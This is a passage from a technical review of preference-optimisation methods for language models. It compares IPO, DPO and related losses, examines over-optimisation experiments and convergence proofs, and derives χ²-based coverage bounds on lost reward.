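The IPO paper's experiments use tiny problems instead of language models. One has a single label for each of three comparisons: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Over 18,000 updates and ten random seeds, DPO moved all probability to A at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large. The IPO result agrees with the formula for its optimum, which gives A a probability of 45% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1 when the reference model is uniform.

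Two other tests are less convincing. One is meant to show that DPO eliminates an answer, C, that never wins. As printed, its data consist of two contradictory labels comparing A and B. Neither loss would give C any gradient on these data, so they cannot have produced the reported result.

The other example has four answers. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO picks the fourth answer and DPO picks the first, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 99% win rate. But if every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by total wins. The fourth answer's three win probabilities add up to 2.25 and the first's to 1.49, so DPO's exact optimum also ranks the fourth answer first. The loss function alone therefore can't explain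 the reported choice, though uneven sampling or unfinished training could.

Azar and colleagues call these experiments "sufficient to prove that IPO is better suited" to sampled preferences, which is too strong. The experiments do confirm that β has no effect on DPO's result when every label agrees and training runs long enough. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

### The 2024 sweep

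In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues ran that test on their three Pythia models, with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for 63 runs. They first fine-tuned each model on the Reddit summaries, then made one pass through 92,000 preference pairs in batches of 128, or about 720 updates. GPT-4 judged summaries of 256 held-out posts at the end of each run and at four intermediate checkpoints.

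The sweep included only one run per setting. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small gaps between two runs could easily be noise. The evidence comes from patterns that recur across many runs.

The main pattern, in which win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, appeared for all three losses. Under a weak penalty, win rates peaked within the first quarter of the epoch, after at most about 180 updates. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 updates.

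Model size made a large difference. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from its reference and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation. Additional runs with DPO and SLiC on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model produced similar humps on a dialogue data set. Rafailov and colleagues tried a length penalty on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but it did not remove the hump and may have made it worse.

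IPO behaved as its theory suggests. It generally ended at a lower KL divergence from the reference model than DPO and SLiC for the same β, and its quality declined less. At 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimization. The sweep used the version of IPO with the larger target, 1/β, so the original version should have stayed even closer to the reference model.

That result matches the predicted direction, but it doesn't show that the finite target caused it. SLiC's hinge loss stops widening a margin once the margin reaches 1/β, the same value as IPO's target in this sweep, yet SLiC performed much like DPO. One difference is that IPO pulls a margin back when updates from other pairs push it past the target, while the hinge loss is flat there.

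The milder decline may also follow from the lower KL divergence, since a run that stays close to its reference cannot show what happens further out. When Tang and colleagues tuned each loss before comparing them, quality peaked at similar levels and at similar distances from the reference. IPO may therefore do mainly what a larger β would do in DPO. That would help a developer who has to choose β in advance, but IPO does not produce better summaries than DPO when both losses are tuned.

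### The fitted curve

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their results with the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence, but R is the win rate instead of the gold score. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, so this β is not the penalty coefficient.

R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at a distance e times as large. The KL divergence at that zero is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, whatever the values of α and β. If quality peaked at a KL of 10, for example, the formula implies that all of the gain would be gone by about 74.

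The formula fitted well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL, did about equally well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped relationship between quality and d, but they don't favour this formula over the simpler quadratic.

The constants in this fit came from the completed runs. Someone about to train a new model would not know them, and neither IPO nor DPO theory supplies them. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, chose their best-of-n formula using small values of n, and it held at a much larger one.

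### Loss and accuracy as predictors

Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy correlated with win rate among models of the same size. Across all sizes, IPO's accuracy had a weak positive correlation with win rate, but only because larger models both ranked the pairs better and wrote better summaries.

This limits what any theorem about the minimum of the loss can predict. A proof that IPO has a unique minimum, or that training gets close to it, is about the loss, and the loss did not track quality in these runs. In pre-training, by contrast, a lower loss usually goes with a more capable model.

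Rafailov and colleagues suggest a reason in an appendix. A language model chooses one token at a time, and one can treat its scores as estimates of the reward that will follow each token. The value of a partial answer then depends on the estimates for every possible next token, including tokens that never follow it in the data. This value is close to the average estimate under the reference model when β is large, and close to the highest estimate when β is small.

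Suppose ten tokens are equally likely under the reference model and each has a true value of 0, but the model wrongly estimates 1 for one of them. The partial answer should then have a value of 0, but it gets 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 0.1. Errors on unseen tokens therefore have a larger effect when the penalty is weak, so a model could rank every training pair correctly and still write poor answers. This explanation fits the sweep, though none of the runs isolated the mechanism.

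### Falling likelihood before and after the peak

The sweep also measured the probability of the preferred answers in held-out pairs. If the initial fine-tuning has made the reference model's own outputs resemble these answers, their average log-ratio is roughly a negative KL divergence, as the first section mentioned:

average of log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is the forward KL divergence, with the reference model first. The penalty in RLHF puts the trained model first and averages over that model's answers.

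This average can fall even as the model improves. Suppose the reference model gives four acceptable summaries a probability of 25% each, and all four appear equally often as preferred answers. Training raises the best one to 55% and lowers the others to 15% each. The model now writes the best summary more than twice as often, but the average log-probability of the preferred answers has fallen by 0.19.

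Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this forward divergence and found the same hump as before. They conclude that some decline is necessary for improvement in the standard pipeline, but that too much is harmful.

The measurement by itself doesn't show which side of the peak a run is on. It is an average, so it can hide pairs whose preferred answer has fallen to almost zero probability. The approximation also depends on the initial fine-tuning. If the preferred answers come from a different model and the reference model rarely writes anything like them, their average probability can rise or fall.

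*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) examined the same relation in larger models. The researchers trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. The best results tended to come when the preferred and rejected answers had intermediate probabilities, not when the preferred answers were most likely and the rejected ones least likely. A quadratic curve relating quality to the preferred answers' log-probability had about 25% less error than a straight line, though the extra parameter guarantees some improvement.

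They also found that entropy was a more useful warning sign than the loss. Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over its ten most likely next tokens. For DPO and IPO, it first rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in quality. For the hinge loss, however, it kept rising, while the ten tokens together lost probability to less likely ones.

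### IPO on larger and newer models

IPO could still over-optimize in the same experiments. Shi and colleagues report that quality could fall when the gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers was very large, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 updates. For the 7-billion-parameter model on the UltraFeedback data, that is about halfway through one epoch. So although the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model barely declined, the same is not true of every model of about that size.

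This result also counts against one explanation of the hump. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the developers of TR-DPO, a method that updates the reference model during training, attributed the hump to the loss flattening out at large margins. The curvature of the DPO loss does fall towards zero as the margin grows, but the IPO loss has the same curvature at every margin, so IPO should not decline if flattening were the main cause.

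Benchmarks provide a separate comparison of the quality of finished models. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) evaluated public checkpoints from 2024 that other researchers had trained with DPO or IPO. The AlpacaEval 2 scores in the table are adjusted for length.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, IPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 18.1% | 13.2% | 10.4% | 7.5% |
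| Mistral-7B, instruct | 36.1% | 28.4% | 16.3% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 25.4% | 22.5% | 15.9% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 43.8% | 42.9% | 32.6% | 30.5% |

IPO scored lower in seven of the eight comparisons, though some of the gaps are small. The table includes only one checkpoint per method, so it can't show whether IPO would have maintained its quality for longer during training. The scores are still evidence against expecting IPO to give better answers just because its optimum is finite.

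### What the squared term restrains

Expanding the IPO loss shows why a finite margin gives so little control over the model as a whole:

(βm − 1)² = 1 − 2βm + β²m²

The middle term rewards a wider margin, and only the squared term limits it. Tang and colleagues showed that if both answers are fresh samples from the current model, the gradient of the average m² points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. In that case, IPO's squared term acts as a KL penalty.

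In offline training, the answers come from an earlier model. If both are independent samples from the reference model, the average of m² is twice the variance of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those samples. A variance does not change when every value falls by the same amount, so the squared term would stay the same even if both answers in every pair lost 99% of their probability. IPO's theory therefore neither predicts nor rules out likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues also observed with IPO in their single-token tests.

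*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the squared term itself drives probability towards answers outside the data. The paper splits the term's gradient into two parts, one of which lowers the probability of both answers. But the other part raises the probability of the answers in the data, and the weights on the two parts cancel on average, so the equation shows only that the squared term permits this drift, not that it causes it.

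Their remedy is to multiply each pair's loss by π(y)/π_ref(y) for both answers, up to a cap, so that the offline pairs stand in for samples from the current model. They tested it with DPO on Llama-3.2-3B and the Reddit summaries, using three seeds and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. At β = 0.01, ordinary DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version did not decline over two epochs, and its KL divergence settled at about 30.

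This fits the idea that offline answers make the restraint ineffective. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that the weights have another effect. As the answers in the data lose probability, their weights shrink and the updates get smaller, so the method also works as automatic early stopping. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

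## Convergence proofs and what converged training does

The equivalence theorem and IPO's finite target both concern the minimum of a loss, but neither shows that training reaches it. Convergence proofs are meant to show this. Many of them rely on one short argument from optimisation theory that uses almost no information about the loss.

### The descent argument

Write f(θ) for the loss as a function of the model's parameters θ. The argument assumes that the gradient ∇f is L-Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. This limits how sharply the loss can curve upwards:

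f(θ + Δ) ≤ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·Δ + (L/2)‖Δ‖²

A gradient step of size 1/L sets Δ to −∇f(θ)/L. Substituting this shows that each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(θ)‖²/(2L). Over T steps the loss cannot fall by more than f₀ − f*, the gap between its starting value and its lowest possible value, so the gradient must have been small at least once:

smallest ‖∇f‖² over T steps ≤ 2L(f₀ − f*)/T

The DPO loss starts at 0.693 and cannot go below 0, so the bound is at most 1.39L/T. Training on random batches adds a noise term but leaves the argument much the same.

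The bound depends on the loss only through L, f₀ and f*. Suppose a developer accidentally reverses every label in the data. If the margins are linear in θ, then L and the starting loss stay the same, and gradient descent moves the parameters just as far in the opposite direction, with the same loss and gradient norm at every step. The convergence guarantee is therefore the same whether the model learns what raters liked or what they disliked.

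The step size in the proof is sure to lower the loss, but it may change the model too much. For a model with linear margins and a single pair of answers whose feature vectors are a distance of 1 apart, L is β²/4, so at β = 0.1 the recommended step size, 1/L, is 400. The first update widens the margin from 0 to 20, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by about 485 million. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127, a slightly larger drop than the theorem guarantees.

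### How the DPO margin grows

In a linear-feature model, every answer y has a fixed feature vector φ(y), and its probability is proportional to e^(θ·φ(y)). The normalising constant cancels in the margin, leaving

m = (θ − θ_ref)·x, where x = φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)

With u = βm, the DPO loss on one pair is log(1 + e^(−u)). If the steps are small, gradient descent follows

du/dt = c/(1 + eᵘ), where c = β²‖x‖²

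Here t is the number of steps times the step size. Multiplying both sides by 1 + eᵘ and integrating from u = 0 gives

u + eᵘ = 1 + ct

The left-hand side therefore grows linearly in time. Once u is large, eᵘ dominates, so u is close to log(ct) and the loss is close to 1/(ct). The next table gives the exact values for β = 0.1.

| Training time, ct | DPO loss | Gradient norm, relative to the start | Margin |
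|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.496 | 78% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 20% | 21.8 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2.1% | 45.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 69.0 |

Each tenfold increase in training time eventually adds about 23 to the margin, which grows without limit. Between the last two rows, the loss falls by only 0.009, which would look flat on a training plot, but the odds between the two answers change by a factor of about ten billion. So in this model, the small gradient guaranteed by the descent argument is a sign that the margin has become very large.

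A standard result for logistic regression gives the same rates for many pairs when some direction in parameter space ranks them all correctly. If conflicting labels rule out such a direction, the margins can settle at finite values.

With one pair, θ keeps moving in the direction of x, and the probability concentrates on whichever answer has features furthest in that direction, even if that answer isn't in the pair. Suppose there is a single feature, with value 2 for the preferred answer A, 1 for the rejected answer B and 3 for an answer C that nobody compared, and all three start out equally likely. When the margin reaches 1, A's probability has fallen from 33% to 24%. At a margin of 5, A has 0.7% and C has 99.3%. The loss meanwhile converges towards zero, as the theory describes.

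### Guarantees about gradients

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, apply the descent argument to a modified DPO loss called P²O. Their algorithm takes K gradient steps on each batch of data before moving to the next. The loss multiplies each answer's implicit reward by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the batch began, and clips that ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. After T batches with step size η, the theorem bounds the average squared gradient norm by

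2(f₀ − f*)/(ηTK) + Kε²G²

where G is an assumed upper limit on the gradient norm. The first term is the usual descent bound. The second doesn't shrink with more training. At the paper's settings of ε = 0.15 and K = 3 it equals 0.0675G², so the typical gradient could stay at 26% of its maximum indefinitely.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss, but clipping introduces kinks. The proof also relies on clipping to limit how far the model moves within a batch. In PPO, which inspired P²O, an answer whose ratio has passed the limit contributes no further gradient. In P²O, the clipped ratio multiplies an implicit reward that still depends on the model, so clipping caps the weight on each update, but the gradient does not vanish and the model can keep moving.

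Liu and colleagues use a companion formula, in which extra steps on a batch reduce noise but add bias, to estimate that the best number of steps per batch, K, is about 6.7. This estimate assumes that an unmeasured constant equals 1. Under the same assumption, the formula gives an error of 0.40 at K = 3 and 0.31 at K = 5, so five steps should work better than three. In the paper's experiments with GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter model, accuracy instead rose from 0.51 at K = 1 to 0.56 at K = 3, then collapsed at K = 5 as the KL divergence passed 60.

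Liu and colleagues regard 6.7 as an upper limit that ignores non-smoothness, and describe the result as qualitative support for the trade-off. A rise followed by a fall fits that description, but a developer who followed the formula would have chosen a setting that broke training. The evidence is also limited, because each data set had only 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs. "Accuracy" here means implicit-reward accuracy, which does not measure the quality of the model's own answers.

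### ComPO and its hidden objective

In *ComPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove convergence for a method with no explicit loss. They designed it for pairs where the reference model gives both answers similar probabilities, because earlier work linked similar answers to likelihood displacement. ComPO makes small changes to the parameters in many random directions. It checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, then combines these yes-or-no results into an update.

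The theorem assumes a hidden objective f that is lower for one model than another exactly when the first gives the preferred answer more probability and the rejected answer less. It also requires f to be smooth, with a gradient concentrated in relatively few parameters. The journal version, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), shows that about 10L(f₀ − f*)/ε² updates are enough for the gradient norm of f to fall below ε at some point, with high probability. This is the descent bound with a constant of 10 instead of 2, because the algorithm must estimate the gradient's direction. Nobody can calculate f or its gradient, so a developer cannot tell which checkpoint the guarantee refers to, as both versions of the paper acknowledge.

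There is a more basic problem, because the assumed f generally cannot exist. Consider three models that give a pair's two answers these probabilities:

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Model 2 improves on model 1 in both respects, so it must have a lower f. Model 3 gives both answers more probability than model 1 does, so neither model counts as better and their f values must be equal. By the same reasoning, models 2 and 3 must have equal f values. Models 1 and 2 must then have equal f values too, which contradicts the first step. A language model can raise both probabilities by taking probability from other answers, so the theorem's main condition fails for any model flexible enough to represent all three cases.

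The algorithm that Chen and colleagues ran on language models also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem's version would have to perturb billions of parameters and solve a constrained optimisation problem at every step. The practical version perturbs only the output layer, replaces the optimisation problem with a normalised sum, sets small entries of the update to zero, and skips the update unless more than 20% of the perturbations succeed. It runs after ordinary DPO has trained on the remaining pairs.

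This combination raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 32.6% with DPO alone to 35.8%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct the win rate rose from 24.1% to 26.2%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. The ComPO figures are the best of five runs, so they overstate typical performance. In a check on one pair with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the preferred answer's log-probability rose as intended, but by at most 0.033, a relative increase in probability of about 3%.

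The journal version adds a bound on lost reward and an online variant that controls the KL divergence using the model's own answers. The bound holds for every checkpoint, including the starting model, so it doesn't establish that training improves anything. Chen and colleagues state that the bound does not cover the practical online algorithm, whose KL estimate and step-size rule are heuristics.

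### Convergence as a description of the optimum

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, use "converges" in a different sense. In their method, a language model gives each solution to a problem a utility U between 0 and 1, and DPO trains on pairs of solutions with different utilities. They state that DPO converges to the model

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(U(y)/β)

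The proof is the DPO equivalence with U as the reward, and it involves no algorithm, step size or rate.

The result also assumes that labels come from Bradley–Terry raters with U as the reward, which does not match the training data. Since utilities differ by at most 1, such raters would prefer the better solution in at most 73% of comparisons. At 0.35, the average gap in the paper's strategy-selection pairs, they would prefer the worse solution 41% of the time. In the actual pairs, the solution with the higher utility is always labeled as preferred. With these labels, further training keeps widening the margin past the value in the theorem, which would be 3.5 for an average pair at β = 0.1.

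The method still worked well in experiments with seven base models, raising the share of problems for which the model chose the best strategy from 35–46% to 68–78%. Mohsin and colleagues also found that the implicit reward rose roughly linearly with utility after training. This is consistent with the models having learned graded differences in quality, but the theorem requires a slope of exactly 1, and longer training on the same pairs would probably make the slope steeper.

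### Training on new answers each round

Two other papers prove the much stronger result that the model itself converges. Both study online DPO, in which the current model generates new answers to be labelled in each round.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, work with a deliberately simple case. An answer is a single number, its reward is minus the squared distance from the correct value w*·x, and the model is a normal distribution with mean w·x and variance σ². Each round minimises the DPO loss exactly, on data that include every possible answer, and the resulting model becomes the reference for the next round. After t rounds, the remaining error in w is the starting error multiplied by

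β/(β + 2tσ₀²)

where σ₀² is the starting variance. With β = 0.1 and σ₀² = 1, 4.8% of the error remains after one round and 0.5% after ten.

The variance shrinks by the same factor, so the model ends up always giving the highest-reward answer. The formula also shows that t rounds at a given β produce the same model as one round at β/t. Replacing the reference each round therefore weakens the penalty for departing from the original model toward zero. This is harmless here because the reward is correct by construction, but with a flawed judge the same procedure would optimise for the judge's errors with no penalty to limit it.

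In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one round of DPO on improved answers beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons, and a second round raised this to 58.6%. Two rounds are too few to test what happens in the limit.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original reference model throughout, so its target is the ordinary RLHF optimum. Using the linear-feature model described above, it proves that the learned model approaches the target exponentially fast in the number of rounds if each batch is large enough. Each round brings the model closer to the target, so its next answers are more informative about the remaining differences.

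They also prove that, in the worst case, offline learning shrinks the error in the parameters no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs from the starting model. Reducing the error to a tenth then takes 100 times as many pairs, whereas the online method needs only a fixed number of extra rounds. The offline limit comes from the information in the labels, so it applies even to a method that minimises its loss perfectly.

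These results assume Bradley–Terry raters, exact minimisation in every round, a target that the model can represent, and answers whose features vary enough under the target model. They also confine the parameters to a ball of fixed radius, which keeps the margin from growing without limit when labels are consistent. None of this carries over to an ordinary offline run on a neural network, but the theorem does concern what a developer cares about. It also correctly predicts that online DPO would outperform the offline version, as it did in the paper's own alignment experiments.

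### Scores after the loss has converged

In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when offline training continues until the loss stops falling. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, with another model ranking the answers, and used GPT-4o as the benchmark judge. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are not adjusted for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, ordinary stopping | AlpacaEval 2, at convergence | Arena-Hard, ordinary stopping | Arena-Hard, at convergence |
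|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.6% | – | 21.4% | – |
| DPO | 41.7% | 30.7% | 30.4% | 17.9% |
| SimPO | 39.8% | 4.6% | 28.7% | 2.4% |
| TGDPO | 43.9% | 43.9% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

Ordinary stopping means one pass through the data with tuned settings. At convergence, DPO had lost its entire gain on AlpacaEval 2 and scored below the starting model on Arena-Hard. SimPO lost nearly every comparison. Zhu and colleagues also note that training with the best settings for DPO barely reduced its loss, so the most useful DPO model was far from the state convergence theorems describe.

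TGDPO, the paper's own method, appears to be an exception. It first trains an ordinary DPO model, then uses that model's implicit rewards to give each token its own weight in a second DPO run. Its two sets of scores are identical because its loss levelled off within the usual single pass. With stronger token weights, the loss levelled off after 50 or 60 steps and the scores were almost as good.

However, the converged models in the table may have moved different distances from the reference model. The tuned DPO run used β = 0.01, while TGDPO used 0.1. Reducing the ordinary DPO loss to 0.1 requires a margin of about 23 at β = 0.1 but about 225 at β = 0.01. TGDPO's token weights make this comparison approximate, but if the converged DPO run kept the tuned run's β, it probably moved much further before its loss flattened. The paper doesn't report the number of steps, learning rate or KL divergence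 for the converged DPO and SimPO runs. The table is therefore weak evidence that TGDPO is immune to over-optimization. It is much better evidence that a model can be badly degraded when its loss has converged, since drops of 11 and 35 points are too large to be noise in the judge.

### What a useful theorem would have to bound

Developers need to know how good the model's own answers will be at a checkpoint they can identify during training. The descent argument bounds the gradient at an unspecified step, and the loss can keep improving after win rates begin to fall. Developers often stop training early for this reason, sometimes based on validation loss, but none of these theorems gives a stopping time.

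A more useful result would begin by bounding how far the model has moved from its reference after a given amount of training. In the linear-feature model this is possible. If no feature vector is longer than B, a standard calculation gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ½B²‖θ − θ_ref‖²

For a single pair, ‖θ − θ_ref‖ equals m/‖x‖, and the growth equation implies that m is at most log(1 + ct)/β. Therefore

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ½ · (B · log(1 + ct)/(β‖x‖))²

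Unlike the loss, this bound covers answers missing from the data. In the earlier example with one feature, shifting the feature values to −1, 0 and 1 leaves the model unchanged and makes B equal to 1. At a margin of 1, the bound is 0.5 and the true KL divergence is 0.27. For a real network, a proof would also have to bound how much the features change during training.

Distance alone still gives only a weak guarantee about quality. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average reward can change by at most √(KL/2). A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the loss of reward to 0.1, but at a KL of 2 the limit is 1, which is the full range of rewards. Preference training often goes well beyond that. For example, the importance-weighted DPO runs of Nguyen and colleagues settled at a KL of about 30 without losing quality. A guarantee at such distances also requires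 information about the rewards of the answers that gain probability, and that information depends on how well the data cover those answers.

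## Coverage bounds on lost reward: derivation and size

A coverage bound limits the reward lost by using the trained model π̂ instead of another model π*, called the comparator. This loss is J(π*) − J(π̂), where J(π) is the average true reward of answers sampled from π. Unlike a convergence proof, the bound therefore concerns the quality of the model's own answers, including answers that nobody compared.

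### Measuring coverage

Suppose the answers in the preference pairs are samples from the reference model. The coverage coefficient of a model π is then

C(π) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y)

which is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over answers that π itself writes. It equals 1 when π is the reference model and grows as π favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. A model that always gives one answer, with reference probability p, has a coefficient of 1/p. In the earlier A/B/C example, the model in which A gains has a coefficient of 1.2, while the model in which A collapses has 4.6.

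A guarantee with single-policy coverage depends only on C(π*), the comparator's coverage coefficient. If the data cover a good model well, the trained model must be nearly as good, even if the data cover every other model poorly. A guarantee with all-policy coverage depends on the largest C(π) among all the models that training could return, so a single badly covered model makes the guarantee useless.

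The distinction comes from offline reinforcement learning, where theorists often use the largest value of the ratio instead of its average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that a finite coefficient for the best policy is necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed data set.

### Why accuracy on the data is not enough

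Suppose a fitted reward is correct for every answer except one, where it is off by 1, and the reference model gives that answer with probability 0.05. The average squared error is then 0.05 over samples from the reference model, but 1 over samples from a model that always gives that answer.

More generally, let ε² be the average squared error of the fitted reward under the reference model. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

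average error under π ≤ √C(π) · ε

In the example, C is 20 and ε is √0.05, so the right-hand side is 1. Since labels depend only on differences between rewards, the full proof applies the same inequality to the error in r(y) − r(y′), with y from π and y′ from the reference model.

The χ² divergence, in the form ½ Σ (π(y) − π_ref(y))²/π_ref(y), equals (C(π) − 1)/2. Penalising it therefore penalises C(π), which determines how wrong the reward could be. The KL divergence grows far more slowly, as the following values show for a model that always gives one answer.

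| Reference probability of the answer | √C, the factor on reward error | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 13.8 |

From the first row to the last, the possible error grows by a factor of 224 and the KL divergence by less than 5.

Pessimism means scoring a model lower when the data contain little information about its answers. Earlier methods did this by collecting every reward function that fitted the data about equally well and judging each model by the one least favourable to it. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this leads to intractable optimisation problems for general function classes such as neural networks. They propose a game between the policy and a reward model instead, which they tested on continuous control tasks rather than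 language models.

### χPO and its link function

A simpler method comes from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Their algorithm, χPO, starts from an RLHF objective with both penalties:

E[r(y)] − β · D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every answer. This gives

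r(y) = β · φ(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + Z, where φ(z) = z + log z

Here π* is the optimum of this objective. The χ² penalty contributes z and the KL penalty contributes log z. As in the derivation of DPO, Z cancels. Writing z⁺ and z⁻ for the probability ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, the loss is

−log σ(β[φ(z⁺) − φ(z⁻)])

The algorithm also clips the difference inside σ to [−2R, 2R], where R is the range of the true reward. DPO uses the same formula with φ(z) = log z and no clipping.

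The KL term ensures that the optimal model gives every answer a positive probability, because log z falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero. Under a χ² penalty alone, the optimal model may give some answers a probability of exactly zero, and the equation for r(y) then fails for those answers. Huang and colleagues show that any positive weight on the KL term, up to the weight used here, gives essentially the same guarantee.

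Adding z greatly reduces how much the optimum can raise the probability of high-reward answers. Under DPO's objective, the optimum can multiply an answer's reference probability by as much as e^(R/β), compared with 1 + R/β under χPO's objective. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 for DPO and 11 for χPO.

The two models with the same DPO loss in the A/B/C example have different χPO losses. At β = 0.1, the χPO loss is 0.594 for the model in which A gains probability and 0.637 for the one in which A collapses. The new loss still doesn't rule out a collapse, because it can also fall to 0.594 when A and B both lose nearly all their probability, if the ratio of their two changes reaches about 8.2 instead of 3.

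### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The answers come from the reference model, and the labels from Bradley–Terry raters.
- The model class Π contains the exact optimum of the χPO objective for the true reward (realizability).
- For every model in the class, the implicit rewards β·φ(z) of any two answers to a prompt differ by at most V.
- Training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

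Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every comparator π* at once, up to constant factors:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V·e^(2R)·√(C(π*)·L/n) + β·C(π*) + V²·e^(4R)·L/(βn)

Here n is the number of pairs and L is log(|Π|/δ), which measures the size of the model class. The only coverage coefficient on the right-hand side is the comparator's.

The first step of the proof bounds the estimation error. As with DPO, minimising the loss fits the implicit reward by maximum likelihood, so standard statistical results imply that ε² is at most about R²·e^(4R)·L/n. The exponential factor arises because the logistic curve flattens at large reward gaps. For example, gaps of 5 and 6 produce preferences of 99.3% and 99.8%, so it takes many labels to tell them apart.

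The second step, the change of distribution, turns this error into an error of √C(π)·ε for any other model π. Because of the clipping, the full proof also has a factor of 2V/R, omitted below.

In the third step, the regulariser cancels the dangerous part. Like a DPO model, π̂ is the optimum of the penalised objective for its own implicit reward. It therefore scores at least as well as π* on that objective, and rearranging gives

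J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C(π*)·ε + penalty(π*) + √C(π̂)·ε − penalty(π̂)

The term √C(π̂)·ε is large if the trained model has very poor coverage, but the β·C(π̂)/2 in its penalty grows faster with C(π̂). The difference √C·ε − β·C/2 is largest when √C = ε/β, where it equals ε²/(2β). This maximum depends only on ε and β, so it holds whatever the trained model's coverage is. A KL penalty can't guarantee such a bound, since C can grow exponentially with KL.

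Of the two remaining terms, one grows with β because a large β keeps the model from getting close to a good comparator, and the other shrinks with β because a small β lets the model exploit errors in the reward. Choosing β in proportion to √(L/(n·C(π*))) balances them and leaves a bound of the same order as the first term. This choice requires the best comparator's coverage, which nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues can still choose β from the other quantities, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C.

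One line of the published proof uses KL ≤ D_χ², which is false in general. If a model always gives the same answer, and the reference model gives that answer with probability 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.69 and the χ² divergence is 0.5. Replacing the inequality with the correct one, KL ≤ 2·D_χ², which appears earlier in the paper, changes only a constant.

The assumption about V limits every probability ratio in the class to roughly V/β, so it excludes models with terrible coverage by assumption. Huang and colleagues reply that this does no harm for χPO, because its optimum satisfies such a limit anyway. DPO's optimum may need ratios as large as e^(R/β), so the same limit could exclude it. They add that combining the limit with an all-policy bound would give a weaker result. The error would then shrink roughly as n^(−1/3), so reducing it to a tenth would take 1,000 times as many pairs instead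 of 100 times as many.

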